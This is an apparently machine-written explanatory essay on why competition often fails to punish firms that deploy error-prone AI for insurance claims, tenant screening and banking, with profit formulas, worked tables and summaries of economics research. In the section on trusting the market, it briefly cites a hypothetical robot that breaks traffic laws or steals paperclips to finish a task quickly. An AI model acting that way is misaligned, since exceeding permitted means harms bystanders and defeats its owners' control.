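# When markets fail to punish firms for deploying less capable AI

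## How competition is supposed to punish a worse service

Firms and public agencies use automated systems to screen tenants and job applicants, settle insurance claims, collect debts and award benefits. Some of these systems do the work worse than the people they replaced. Economists usually expect competition to get rid of them, because customers who receive bad service go elsewhere, and the firm loses money until it repairs the system or hires the people back. The revenue a firm loses is its market penalty. Competition works this way in some trades but not others, depending mostly on who suffers the error and what that person can do about it.

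Suppose a supermarket's checkout software charges four dollars for milk labeled three dollars on the shelf. The shopper can compare the receipt with the shelf label and see that the shop made a mistake. The service desk refunds the dollar. If the error keeps happening, the shopper can switch to another supermarket, and the shop could lose years of that household's grocery spending over a few dollars. The shop will want to fix the software even if no regulator tells it to.

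Now suppose a health insurer's software wrongly refuses to pay for a scan. The insurer writes to the patient that the scan is medically unnecessary, and the patient has no good way to check whether this is true. The patient's employer picked the insurer, so switching would mean waiting for the next enrollment period or changing jobs. The insurer keeps the money it would have spent on the scan. Even if both systems made mistakes equally often, only the supermarket would lose money from them.

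### From an error to a lost customer

A system's deployer is the firm or agency that puts it to use, as distinct from the vendor that builds or sells it. An error leaves the deployer worse off only if someone notices it, traces it to the deployer, and is able to leave, complain or sue, and the resulting loss exceeds what the deployer saved by using the system.

Customers can easily tell when milk is bad, but they have trouble judging a service that calls for expertise. Economists use the term credence good for a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it, and the usual examples are car repairs and medical treatment. A firm can provide such a service badly for years without losing customers over it, because they don't know it is bad.

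Companies do little to fill the gap themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 incidents in which AI systems caused harm and compared 1,901 of them with the risk disclosures that the companies involved had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before and after each incident. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and half belonged to a type of risk that the company never disclosed at all. Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures (malfunctions, errors and attacks) but for only 2% of harms to public information, democratic processes and the distribution of power. This is largely because the law requires a company to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, so harm to outsiders enters the filings only once it threatens the company's finances. Matching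 incidents to filings takes some judgment, and language models did most of the coding, with human checks. But even on the loosest test, which counted disclosure of any AI harm as a match, 26% of the incidents had no match. Investors might put pressure on a firm where customers cannot, but the filings inform them mainly about dangers to the firm itself.

The error is also hard to trace. A patient with an unpaid bill might blame the hospital's billing office, the doctor who filled in the form, the employer's plan or the insurer, and may never learn that software made the decision, let alone which vendor supplied it.

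The economist Albert Hirschman gave customers' possible responses to a worse service their standard names, exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). Customers can leave only if there is a rival to go to and switching is not too expensive or difficult. Complaining works only if someone inside the firm has a reason to listen, and often the reason is that the customer might otherwise leave. Neither response does much for someone who was never a customer, such as a rejected tenant. The tenant's loss is an externality, a harm that a decision causes to someone who had no part in it and is not compensated.

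There is fairly direct evidence that the damage to a company's reputation depends on whom it has wronged. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied 40 cases in which British regulators penalized listed companies between 2001 and January 2011. The regulators normally announced a case only once, at the end, along with the fine, so the share price movement around that day gives an unusually clean measure of the market's reaction. When a company had wronged its own customers or investors, for instance by mis-selling financial products, its shares fell by 2.62% over three days, after adjusting for market movements. When it had wronged third parties, for instance through weak controls on money laundering, its shares rose by 0.24%, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. Fines and compensation were far too small to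 explain the difference. Across the whole sample, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fines.

None of those cases was about AI, most of the companies were financial firms, and forty is a small sample. Still, share prices did not move when the people harmed were third parties, even though the regulator had already publicly identified the harm and traced it to the company.

The case that markets punish bad AI is much stronger for chatbots that talk to a firm's own customers. In *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of documented failures of language-model applications, damage to reputation was the main harm to the deployer in almost 90% of the incidents. About a fifth of those incidents had severe consequences, and often the deployer took the system offline. This is plausible because a customer can post a screenshot of an absurd answer within minutes. The collection includes only failures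 that somebody noticed and reported, so its figures don't show how many go unnoticed. Even among the reported failures, financial loss was the deployer's main harm in only two cases.

A bad system can save the deployer more than its errors cost, even when customers notice the errors and leave. The savings on wages are large, and some errors, like the refused scan, save money themselves.

### Measuring a system against the people it replaces

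Less capable AI is an automated system that makes more errors, or worse ones, than the people who did the task before or would otherwise do it. The term covers simple rule-based software as well as language models. The error rate of those people on the same task is the human baseline. A system that gets 5% of claims wrong is less capable if clerks get 2% wrong, but an improvement if they get 8% wrong.

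A comparison between people and AI models has to use the same task for both, because different things are hard for each. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested people and 18 AI models on short everyday questions, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models were weak at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for people. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (rank correlation −0.64). A firm can therefore learn very little from a model's reasoning scores about how it will compare with clerks at reading scanned claim forms.

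Test conditions also have to match those of actual use. Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) trace the failure to one of the model's inputs, which was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That input revealed the diagnosis in testing, but on a ward it isn't yet available when a prediction would be useful.

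Counting errors without weighing them can also mislead. Suppose clerks handling 100 claims of $1,000 each make four mistakes of $50, and a system handling the same claims makes two mistakes, each of them a refusal of the whole claim. The system makes half as many errors, but they cost $2,000 instead of $200. The same mistake can also be trivial in one job and serious in another. In 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or wrong in a single element, which is harmless in a count of coffee mugs but may not be in a drug dose or an account number. Errors also hurt different people. A wrong payment hurts the insurer and a wrong refusal hurts the patient, but a single error rate combines the two.

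### The deployer decides how good the system is

The strongest models now score higher than people on many tests, including this one. A single human rater, without a calculator or other aids, got 90.8% of the benchmark's core questions right, while the five best models got 96% to 98% on one try. A customer can't learn from these scores which model handles the claim. The deployer picks the model, sets how much computation it spends on reasoning before it answers (its "effort"), and decides how much human checking to pay for.

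Accuracy on one try also overstates the reliability of a system that has to do the same job thousands of times. Kelly and colleagues wrote four close variants of each question, with names changed or clauses reordered, and ran each variant six times. From the results they estimated how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. On that measure the top five models averaged 85.8%. Averaged over all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. A deployer who tests before launch should find the questions that the model always gets wrong, but can miss intermittent errors that later turn up in a customer's file.

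Cheaper choices widen the gap, as these results from Kelly and colleagues show:

| Model and setting | Right on one try | Right on all sixteen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest effort | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low effort | 94.9% | 74.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, highest effort | 91.7% | 67.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low effort | 79.3% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, high effort | 83.8% | 44.7% |
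| Gemini 3.6 Flash, minimal effort | 55.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high effort | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Six of the 18 models scored below the human raters on one try even at their highest effort setting, and three more fell below them at low effort. Whether a system counts as less capable AI can therefore depend on the effort setting in the deployer's account. Some models barely change with effort. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, did as well at low effort as at the highest.

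The percentages do not carry over to claims handling or tenant screening. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong and whose original version at least three of four human raters had solved, which biases the comparison against the models. The relevant result for deployers is how much the percentages vary between settings.

Many consequential decisions do not involve models of this sort. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped compile a list of about 50 applications of machine learning that predict how people will behave or fare and make decisions about them based on those predictions, including applications for insurance risk and criminal risk. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, chiefly regression on a few hand-picked variables, so progress at the frontier does not help a person whom an old scoring formula turns down.

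Checking costs money too. Narayanan and Kapoor think that having a person approve every automated decision usually removes much of the benefit of automating, so either the reviewers approve decisions without really checking them or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer audits and monitoring, with people stepping in when something looks wrong. The deployer again decides how much of this to pay for.

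### The case for trusting the market

Narayanan and Kapoor are nevertheless optimistic about most commercial uses of AI, and they make what is probably the best argument for relying on competition. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they expect organizations to keep people in control of it mainly for commercial reasons. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," they write. Part of their reasoning is that organizations don't trust a new system with important decisions until it has worked reliably on smaller ones. If it misbehaves on those, its owner shuts it down and redesigns it. They give the example of a robot that is told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible and ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips.

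The case that competition punishes a worse service is stronger than the robot example suggests. Many errors hurt the deployer rather than its customers. Software that orders the wrong stock or pays an invoice twice costs its owner money even if nobody outside the firm notices. When errors do hurt customers, not all of them need to be vigilant. A supermarket cannot tell which shoppers read their receipts, so a careful minority protects the rest. Some history also supports the optimists. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that self-driving car companies with better safety records have also done better commercially, though they concede that the opposite has happened in social media, where it is much harder to trace harm to a product.

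They accept that the market does not always manage this. Races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, they write, citing fire safety in American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. Firms in those industries could pass the costs of poor safety on to others, and neither consumers nor workers could easily judge how safe the product or workplace was, so careful firms had to compete with firms that cut corners. They argue that ending such a race takes regulation that makes firms bear the costs themselves, for example through inspections, liability or labeling. Overall, they think market forces will be enough in many cases and regulation should fill the gaps.

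The size of the gaps depends a good deal on what counts as failure in those early trials, which the deployer runs. A robot that steals paperclips embarrasses its owner, but claims software that wrongly refuses too many claims could look like a success in an insurer's trial, because the insurer sees lower spending while each patient sees only their own refusal letter.

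## Why a worse system can still raise profit

Whether claims software raises an insurer's profit depends on the wages it saves, the money its errors bring in and the money they cost. The calculation compares the software with the clerk it replaced on a single decision, such as one claim or one rental application.

- *s* is the labor cost the deployer saves, after paying for the software.
- *d* is the number of extra errors per decision, meaning the system's error rate minus the human baseline.
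- *g* is what the deployer gains from each extra error.
- *c* is the chance that someone traces an error back to the deployer.
- *L* is what the deployer then loses in customers, damages and fines.

The deployer's profit per decision changes by

*s* + *d*(*g* − *cL*)

The deployer saves on every decision, while the worse system makes extra errors on only a few. Each extra error earns the deployer *g* and exposes it to an expected loss of *cL*. The market penalty is part of *L*, so the expected penalty falls as *c* falls.

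Society's gain differs from the deployer's because someone else bears the error. That person is the counterparty, the claimant, debtor or applicant on the other side of the decision, who may or may not be the deployer's customer. If the counterparty's full loss is *H*, society gains

*s* − *d*(*H* − *g*)

The deployer's gain *g* comes out of the counterparty's loss, so society loses only the remainder. *L* drops out because it only moves money, to the victim as damages or to a rival when customers leave. Lawyers' fees are a real cost, but the formula leaves them out. The two expressions differ by *d*(*H* − *cL*), so they are equal when *cL* = *H*, that is, when the deployer's expected loss from an error equals the victim's loss.

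### A worked example

Suppose an insurer's software saves $5 of labor per claim but wrongly refuses five more claims per hundred than the clerks did. Each wrong refusal saves the insurer $300. The patient loses that $300 plus the equivalent of $700 in delay, worse health and hours on the phone, for a total of $1,000. If someone traces the error to the insurer, the insurer loses $1,000. These figures are invented for illustration.

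| Deployer's gain per error | Chance of tracing | Change in profit per claim | Society's gain per claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $300 | 1% | +$19.50 | −$30 |
| $300 | 50% | −$5 | −$30 |
| $0 | 1% | +$4.50 | −$45 |
| $0 | 50% | −$20 | −$45 |

In the first row, a wrong refusal brings in $300 and carries an expected loss of $10, so the insurer earns $290. At five wrong refusals per hundred claims, that adds $14.50 per claim to the $5 saved on labor. Over a million claims, the insurer gains $19.5 million and society loses $30 million. If half of all errors come to light, the expected loss rises to $500 per error, and the insurer would earn more by keeping its clerks. It breaks even when 40% of errors come to light.

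The last two rows describe errors that don't benefit the deployer, such as a landlord's software turning away a good tenant when the next applicant is just as good. At a 1% chance of tracing, the landlord still profits, because the $5 saved on labor exceeds the expected loss of 50 cents. Society does worse than in the insurer's case, since nobody gains the $300. So small labor savings and a low chance of getting caught are enough to lead a deployer to use a system that makes too many errors, even if it gains nothing from them.

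Under the formula, a worse system can also be worth having. If each extra error cost its victim $60 and brought the deployer nothing, society would gain $2 per decision, so going back to clerks would be wasteful.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models how organizations divide work between people and AI. In the model, the cost of using AI can include the probability of failure, the size of the loss, how visible the error is and how far others hold the organization responsible. The firm adds these risks to its direct costs and, in the simplest version, gives the whole task to whichever is cheaper, person or machine. It splits the task only if the costs tie or an outside constraint makes a split the better choice. The risk of error therefore doesn't guarantee that a firm will keep a clerk to check the software, because the software may still be cheaper after that risk is counted.

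That model and the formula above take the risk costs as given, but in practice a deployer has some control over them. For example, an insurer can make its mistakes harder to find by sending form letters instead of explaining each refusal in detail. So *c* depends partly on decisions by the firm, which profits when *c* is low.

### Why better AI does not cure the problem

Removing one error changes the deployer's profit by *cL* − *g*. For the insurer with a 1% chance of tracing, profit falls by $290. If a supplier offered it a model as accurate as the clerks, its gain per claim would fall from $19.50 to $5, so it would turn down the better model even at the same price.

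When errors bring the deployer nothing, accuracy is worth something to the deployer, but far less than to society. Halving the extra errors, from 5 in 100 decisions to 2.5, is worth $25 per decision to society but only 25 cents to the landlord whose errors have a 1% chance of being traced. If the better model costs a dollar more per decision, the landlord won't buy it. But AI prices tend to fall, and once the difference drops below 25 cents, the landlord will switch. When *g* exceeds *cL*, the deployer never switches, because every extra error raises its profit and cheaper AI only increases *s*.

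*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) applies the same weighing of costs and benefits to the choice of AI system. In its model, a firm that uses AI picks the accuracy that maximizes labor savings minus the cost of the system. If each improvement in accuracy saves more in labor than it costs, the firm automates fully, up to the accuracy the task requires. If even the least accurate system costs more than it saves, the firm leaves the work to people. The benefit of accuracy in this calculation is saved labor, so a patient's $700 would count only if the patient could make the firm pay.

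Taken literally, the formula implies that the insurer with a 1% chance of tracing should refuse every claim. No insurer does this, because *c* rises with the number of errors. Employers, doctors and regulators would notice if refusals went up tenfold. A more realistic insurer lets errors grow until the next one costs as much as it brings in. That limits the damage, but it also means the number of errors depends on how much outsiders will tolerate, and hardly at all on what the technology can do.

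When an error costs the deployer money, as when an insurer pays a fraudulent claim, *g* is negative and the insurer is willing to pay for a model that avoids the error. A better model can therefore reduce wrong payments while leaving wrong refusals unchanged.

Firms have too little incentive to check an AI's output for the same reason they have too little incentive to buy a better model. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each deployer pays the full cost of checking its AI's work but bears only a fraction of the harm that checking misses. A planner acting for society would set that fraction at one. Weak liability, lax enforcement, and diffuse or delayed harm push it toward zero. For the landlord it is *cL*/*H*, or 1%. Firms also check too little because other firms share in the benefits, such as precedents, tools and knowledge about safety.

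### So-so automation and the wage premium

So far the labor saving *s* has counted as a full gain to society, but the actual gain is often smaller, and sometimes much smaller.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for technology good enough to replace workers but not good enough to raise productivity much. Automation takes tasks away from workers, but it also makes production cheaper, which lets firms expand and hire for other tasks. When a technology is very productive, this hiring can make up for the lost tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) argues that the threat to jobs and wages comes from so-so technologies, because they displace workers without creating much new demand for them.

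Acemoglu's examples, in Robohub's *study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, are supermarket self-checkouts and airline phone menus. At a self-checkout, shoppers do the cashier's work for free, so part of the shop's saving comes from their labour. The extra work on each visit is too small to make most of them change shops.

Some so-so automation also hurts the firm that uses it. The business school MIT Sloan gives the example of Tesla, whose decision to fully automate its California assembly plant led to delays and malfunctions. Elon Musk later admitted that these resulted from a mistake. Tesla bore the costs itself, so it had a strong reason to notice them.

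*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) gives one reason a firm might adopt a technology that barely raises productivity. Some workers cost the firm more than they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and handles ten claims an hour, so each claim costs the firm $3. Any other job open to the clerk would pay $20 an hour. The extra $10 is a wage premium, which economists call a rent. It might come from union bargaining, licensing rules, social norms, or an employer's wish to pay enough that staff work hard and stay. Extra pay for dangerous work or rare skills is not a rent.

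Now suppose software handles a claim for $2.50. The calculation goes like this:

1. The firm compares $2.50 with $3.00 and automates, saving 50 cents per claim.
2. The clerk moves to the $20 job. If that wage reflects what the clerk produces there, society gains $2.00 of other work for each claim the clerk no longer handles.
3. Society has spent $2.50 on software to free $2.00 worth of labor, so it is 50 cents worse off per claim.
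4. The clerk loses $1.00 per claim, of which the firm gains half. The other half is gone.

Automation can raise a firm's profit while lowering the economy's productivity, even if the software makes no mistakes. Firms have the strongest reason to automate the jobs with the largest wage premiums, meaning pay above what staff could get elsewhere, because automating them saves the most money. If software can do two jobs equally well and cheaply, the firm will start with the one that pays a premium.

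Getting rid of overpaid jobs can be inefficient, because high wages make employers hire too few people for such jobs. The last person hired at $30 an hour has to bring in at least $30 an hour, so moving that person to a $20 job puts them in less valuable work.

Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for this pattern in US data from 1980 to 2016. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race or ethnicity, and immigrant status. For each group, they estimated the share of tasks that automation had taken over. They based the estimate on which industries the group worked in, how much it specialized in routine jobs, and how much of the fall in labor's share of each industry's income was associated with the spread of robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery.

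They then measured the lost premiums in two ways. First, they compared wage changes within each group. The lowest-paid members presumably earn no premium, so a fall in their wages reflects weaker demand for their labor, and any larger fall among better-paid members reflects lost premiums. For every ten percentage points of tasks lost to automation, wages fell by about 16% near the bottom of a group and by 25% to 30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles. Second, they tracked workers' movement out of high-premium jobs, using four proxies for the premium: pay differences between industries and occupations, the pay cuts of people who lost a job and found another, and two measures of how often people quit, since people seldom quit a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere. The two approaches gave similar results. On average, the jobs lost to automation had paid about 35% more than the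 workers' alternatives.

A shortcut shows why that number matters so much. Leaving aside knock-on effects on other workers, the productivity gain from automating a task is proportional to

(1 + *r*)*p* − *r*

where *r* is the wage premium and *p* is the share of the labor cost that automation saves. The first term is the firm's saving and the second is the premium the worker loses. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that automation saves 30% of labor costs. With a 35% premium, the firm's saving is 0.405 and the worker's loss is 0.35, so about 86% of the gain disappears.

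In their full calculation, which includes the knock-on effects, lost premiums offset 90% of the productivity gains from automation. By their estimate, cost savings raised US productivity by 3% over the 36 years, and the loss of high-premium jobs took back 2.7 points of that. The offset falls to 60% if the premium was only 20%, while a premium of 50% would mean that automation lowered productivity by about half a percent. Their headline range of 60% to 90% comes from these calculations.

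The range covers uncertainty about the premium but not about the 30% saving. That figure comes from research on industrial robots and is applied to every kind of automation for lack of better data. The shortcut suggests that the result is sensitive to the size of the saving. If the average saving were 40% and the premium 35%, lost premiums would offset about 65% of the gain. The estimate also assumes that only routine tasks were automated and that wage premiums do not shrink enough to save the jobs.

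The paper appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in May 2026, but its data stop in 2016, before language models were in commercial use. Its evidence is about industrial robots and office software, so it can't show how much of today's AI fits the pattern. Acemoglu fears that a lot of it will. According to Bloomberg's *How 'Meh' AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025), he worries most about AI that lets companies cut jobs without any real boost to productivity.

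The software in that model does the job as well as the worker, so society's loss from the wage premium is separate from its loss from errors, and the two add up. If $3 of the insurer's $5 labor saving was wage premium, society's loss in the first row of the table rises from $30 to $33 per claim, while the insurer's profit stays the same. In *Study* (Dizikes, 2026), an MIT News article about the research, Acemoglu says, "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity." The article's example is a call center whose new technology makes the business less productive and more profitable.

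### Whether more competition helps

A firm that serves people badly usually risks losing them to a rival that serves them well, but in the insurance example the better rival has higher costs. An insurer that keeps its clerks spends $5 more on labor per claim and pays out $15 more on claims that the software would have refused. After subtracting what it saves by avoiding errors it would be blamed for, its costs are $19.50 higher per claim. The insurer that uses the software can put half of that difference into lower premiums and still make more profit per claim. Employers choosing between the two plans can see the prices but can't easily see the refusals, so more competition on price could drive out the insurer that keeps its clerks.

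Competition can also make firms hurry. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two AI developers deciding when to release a product that might be unsafe. A firm that launches in the first of two periods learns by the end of that period whether its product is safe, and withdraws it if it isn't. A firm that waits can test its product privately in the meantime. The tests never fail a safe product but can miss an unsafe one. A firm pays for only part of the harm that an unsafe launch does to society. A firm that launches first keeps more than half of the market if its rival joins later, because it has gathered user data or because customers face switching costs. The two products tend to share faults, since developers build on similar foundations.

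With only one firm in the market, there is a simple condition under which it launches exactly when society would want it to. Its liability has to equal

*D*/(1 + *C*)

where *D* is the total harm and *C* is the benefit consumers get from a safe product, as a multiple of the firm's profit. If a safe product brings the firm $100 million and consumers another $100 million, the firm should pay for half of the harm. The reasoning is that the firm counts only half of the benefit when it decides, so counting all of the harm would make it too cautious. If consumers get nothing, *C* is zero and the firm should bear everything, which is the earlier condition *cL* = *H*.

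With two firms, the right level of liability is no longer enough. It aligns their joint interest with society's, but each firm still has an interest in beating the other. To illustrate with the model's formulas, suppose there is a 55% chance that both products are unsafe and a 45% chance that both are safe, and that private tests catch every fault. A safe product earns $100 million per period across the whole market, and an unsafe launch costs $100 million in liability, which the firms split if both have launched. The first to launch keeps 80% of the market. The table gives each firm's expected profit in millions of dollars for this case and a second one.

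| | Both wait | Both launch early | Only one launches early | The one that waits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% risk, perfect tests, 80% share for first firm | 22.5 | 17.5 | 26.0 | 9.0 |
| 62% risk, tests catch 75% of faults, 60% share for first firm | 5.4 | 7.0 | −1.2 | 15.2 |

In the first case, the two firms earn the most in total if both wait for the test results. But each firm earns more by launching, whether the other waits ($26 million against $22.5 million) or launches ($17.5 million against $9 million). So both launch a product that is more likely than not to be unsafe, and each earns $17.5 million instead of the $22.5 million it would have earned if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

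With a smaller head start, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If the first firm to launch keeps only 70% of the market, neither has reason to launch while the other waits. But a firm that thinks its rival is about to launch will want to launch too. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out, and it considerably widens the range of conditions under which firms launch too early.

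The second case has the opposite problem, too little entry. The risk is higher, the tests are worse and the head start is smaller. Both firms would now earn more if they launched together, but neither wants to go first, so both wait. A firm that launches alone can expect to lose $1.2 million, while its rival learns for free whether the product is safe and can expect to make $15.2 million. The cause is again that the firms' products share their faults, which makes one firm's launch a useful experiment for the other.

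"Too little" here means less than would maximize the firms' joint profit. When the potential harm is very large and the two periods count about equally, society is better off if nobody launches early, so this hesitation does not harm it. The race to the bottom is the more serious problem. Choi and colleagues find that it becomes more likely as the first firm's advantage grows and as the products become more alike. They suggest raising liability in line with the harm, supporting open models to reduce the advantage of going first, and regulating risky releases directly where that isn't enough.

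The model is about developers releasing a technology with catastrophic potential, so it applies only imperfectly to an insurer installing claims software. It also makes bad products easier for the market to punish, because everyone knows after one period whether a launched product is safe, and unsafe ones disappear. In insurance, a wrongly refused claim may never come to light, and the insurer can carry on.

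### Lost spending is a separate problem

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives another argument that competition leads to too much automation, one that doesn't depend on the AI being bad. Workers are also customers, so when a firm replaces its staff, it keeps all of the savings, but the sales lost because its former workers spend less are spread across every firm in the market.

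Suppose a task costs $100 in wages and $30 with AI, so that automating it saves $70. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income from a new job or benefits, and workers spend half their income on this industry's products. The industry then loses $35 in sales. With seven equal firms, the one that automated the task loses only $5 of that, and the other six lose the remaining $30. The firm that automated gains $65 after its lost sales, while the industry gains $35.

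Each further task is harder to automate than the last, so a firm stops when the cost of fitting AI into the next task reaches $65. The seven firms would be best off as a group if they stopped at $35, so each automates almost twice as much as is best for the group. A single firm would avoid this problem because it would bear the whole loss, while very many firms would automate twice as much as is best for them. Workers and owners both end up poorer. Talking to one another doesn't help, because each firm does better by automating this much, whatever the others do. Of the policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider, only a tax on each automated task brings automation back to the level that is best for the group, and in this example it would be $30. Raising the AI's output per task makes the excess automation worse, since each firm then hopes to take sales from its rivals, but the gains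 cancel out when all of them do it.

The result rests on some strong assumptions. The model has one industry, one period and identical firms, and in the basic version wages are fixed and owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Relaxing several of these assumptions narrows the gap in some versions but rarely closes it. The most important assumption is that no other spending replaces what is lost. In a well-functioning economy, owners' extra savings would push interest rates down until someone else borrowed and spent the money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that their argument needs an obstacle to this, such as interest rates already near zero. They present the result as a weakness in how markets work rather than evidence of a crisis already under way.

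In the basic model, AI does every task as well as the worker it replaces, so the extra errors *d* are zero, but firms still automate too much. The insurer would still profit from wrong refusals even if every displaced claims clerk found an equally good job the next day and no spending were lost. A tax on automation would make the software less attractive to the insurer, but it would not make the remaining software more accurate.

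*The Reverse Big Push*, a reply by Banerjee and Wang (2026), does take quality into account. Its firms are local service businesses, such as law offices and design studios, that all use the same AI model. They can keep a full team of specialists to work with the AI or let it take over part of the team's work. A full team does better work, and customers recognize this and pay for it. But salaries are a fixed cost, whereas AI charges rise and fall with the number of orders.

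Suppose a firm with a full team keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the AI, and a firm that has automated half of its team's work keeps 70 cents. The full team costs $100,000 and the half team $50,000. With sales of $300,000, the firm earns a profit of $170,000 with the full team and $160,000 with the half team. With sales of $200,000, it earns $80,000 with the full team and $90,000 with the half team, so the worse service is more profitable when the market is slow. Since local salaries pay for local services, layoffs at enough firms can reduce sales to the point where layoffs are more profitable.

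Banerjee and Wang find that an area can settle into either state. Every firm earns more when all of them keep their teams, but a firm that rebuilt its team alone in a depleted market would lose money. Because the good state sustains itself once firms return to it, Banerjee and Wang propose a temporary payment from firms that automate to firms that keep their teams, whereas Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model requires a lasting tax. Customers in Banerjee and Wang's model can see exactly what they are getting and pay less for worse service, so the market does penalize it. Firms still offer the worse service because they have too few sales to cover the cost of a better one.

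## Customers who cannot judge the service or cannot leave it

Real customers often can't respond to bad service as easily as those in Banerjee and Wang's model. Some never find out that a service has declined, and others notice but stay because leaving would be worse for them than the bad service.

### What it costs to leave

Changing banks takes several hours of paperwork, and a payment may go astray. These are switching costs, the term economists use for the money, time, risk or lost benefits involved in changing supplier. Paul Klemperer worked out much of the theory in the 1980s. *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, by Farrell and Klemperer, describes how firms fight for new customers with introductory offers and price wars, because a customer who is hard to move will be profitable later. Once customers have settled in, they are slow to change supplier even if another becomes better or cheaper.

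Suppose a bank replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot, and a customer now spends two extra hours a year sorting out problems. If the customer values an hour at $20, the change costs them $40 a year. Moving to another bank would take five hours ($100), lose them a $50 loyalty benefit, and carry a 10% risk of a missed payment that costs $300 (an expected $30), for a total of $180. If the customer expects to keep the new account for three years, the better service would be worth only $120, so they stay.

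More generally, let *S* be the switching cost, *T* the number of years the customer looks ahead, and *p* the chance that the rival really is better. Leaving pays only if the yearly loss is greater than

*S*/(*pT*)

The same $180 can hold a customer through quite different amounts of bad service:

| What the customer expects | Yearly loss at which leaving pays | Extra hours a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
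| Rival certainly better, three years ahead | $60 | 3 |
| Rival 50% likely to be better, three years ahead | $120 | 6 |
| Rival certainly better, one year ahead | $180 | 9 |
| Rival 50% likely to be better, one year ahead | $360 | 18 |

If the bank knows this, it can let the service worsen to just short of the threshold without losing the customer. The second row matters a lot for AI because, when every bank is installing a chatbot, a customer has little reason to expect better service from another bank.

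There is a good argument that customers who cannot easily leave a bank are harmed less than they seem to be, because banks compete to sign them up. Banks know what a settled customer is worth, so they pay to attract new ones, and Farrell and Klemperer think this competition can adequately replace the ordinary kind and can even be fiercer. Suppose a chatbot saves a bank $25 per customer each year, or $75 over three years. Strong competition could force the bank to give new customers all $75 as a welcome bonus. If the bank had simply raised its fees by $75, the bonus would cancel the increase and nobody would be worse off. But if the chatbot's worse service wastes $120 worth of a customer's time, the customer is still $45 worse off after the bonus, and the bank has gained nothing. Customers who opened their accounts before the chatbot replaced phone staff get no bonus at all.

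A bank could promise a new customer a competent person on the phone, which would cost the bank $75 over three years and be worth $120 to the customer. But the promise would be hard to enforce, because it is much harder to specify in a contract what counts as good help with a future problem than to specify a fee.

### How long people stay put

Customers often stay with a service when a simple calculation would show that they should leave. The best-known measurement comes from the economist Benjamin Handel, who studied health plans at an employer that changed its premiums. Existing employees kept their old plan by default, while new ones had to choose at the new prices. LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), Handel's summary of the research, compares two groups of about 1,500 employees with almost identical demographics, one that joined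 the year before the change and one that joined just after it. The newcomers were much less likely to pick the comprehensive plan, which had become more expensive. Many in the earlier group still had it because it was their default.

Handel then fitted a model that also accounted for each employee's health risk and dislike of risk. He estimated that employees gave up $2,032 a year on average by not moving to the plan that suited them best.

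That figure comes from one employer, and it depends on the model's estimate of how much people value being well insured, since a cautious person may have good reasons to keep a generous plan. The figure also can't distinguish people who dreaded the paperwork from people who forgot about it. Still, the employees were overlooking premiums listed in their enrollment materials. Claims handling is much harder to compare between plans, so members would probably be even slower to leave an insurer whose claims software got worse.

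In insurance, making it easier to leave doesn't always help. Handel (2011), in *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets*, worked out what would happen if employees paid more attention. With premiums held fixed, they were better off. But healthy people tend to move to cheaper plans, which leaves sicker people in the generous ones and pushes up the premiums there. When premiums could adjust, the extra attention doubled the existing loss from this sorting. Easier switching can still help overall where insurers have a lot of market power, or where regulators compensate plans that attract sicker members.

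Banking offers evidence closer to automated service. Buell, Campbell and Frei (2009), in *Are Self-Service Customers Satisfied or Stuck?*, followed 26,924 customers of a large US bank who had recently visited a branch. They counted each customer's transactions through every channel in 2003 and surveyed the customers about their satisfaction. By the end of 2004, about 6% of the customers had closed all their accounts.

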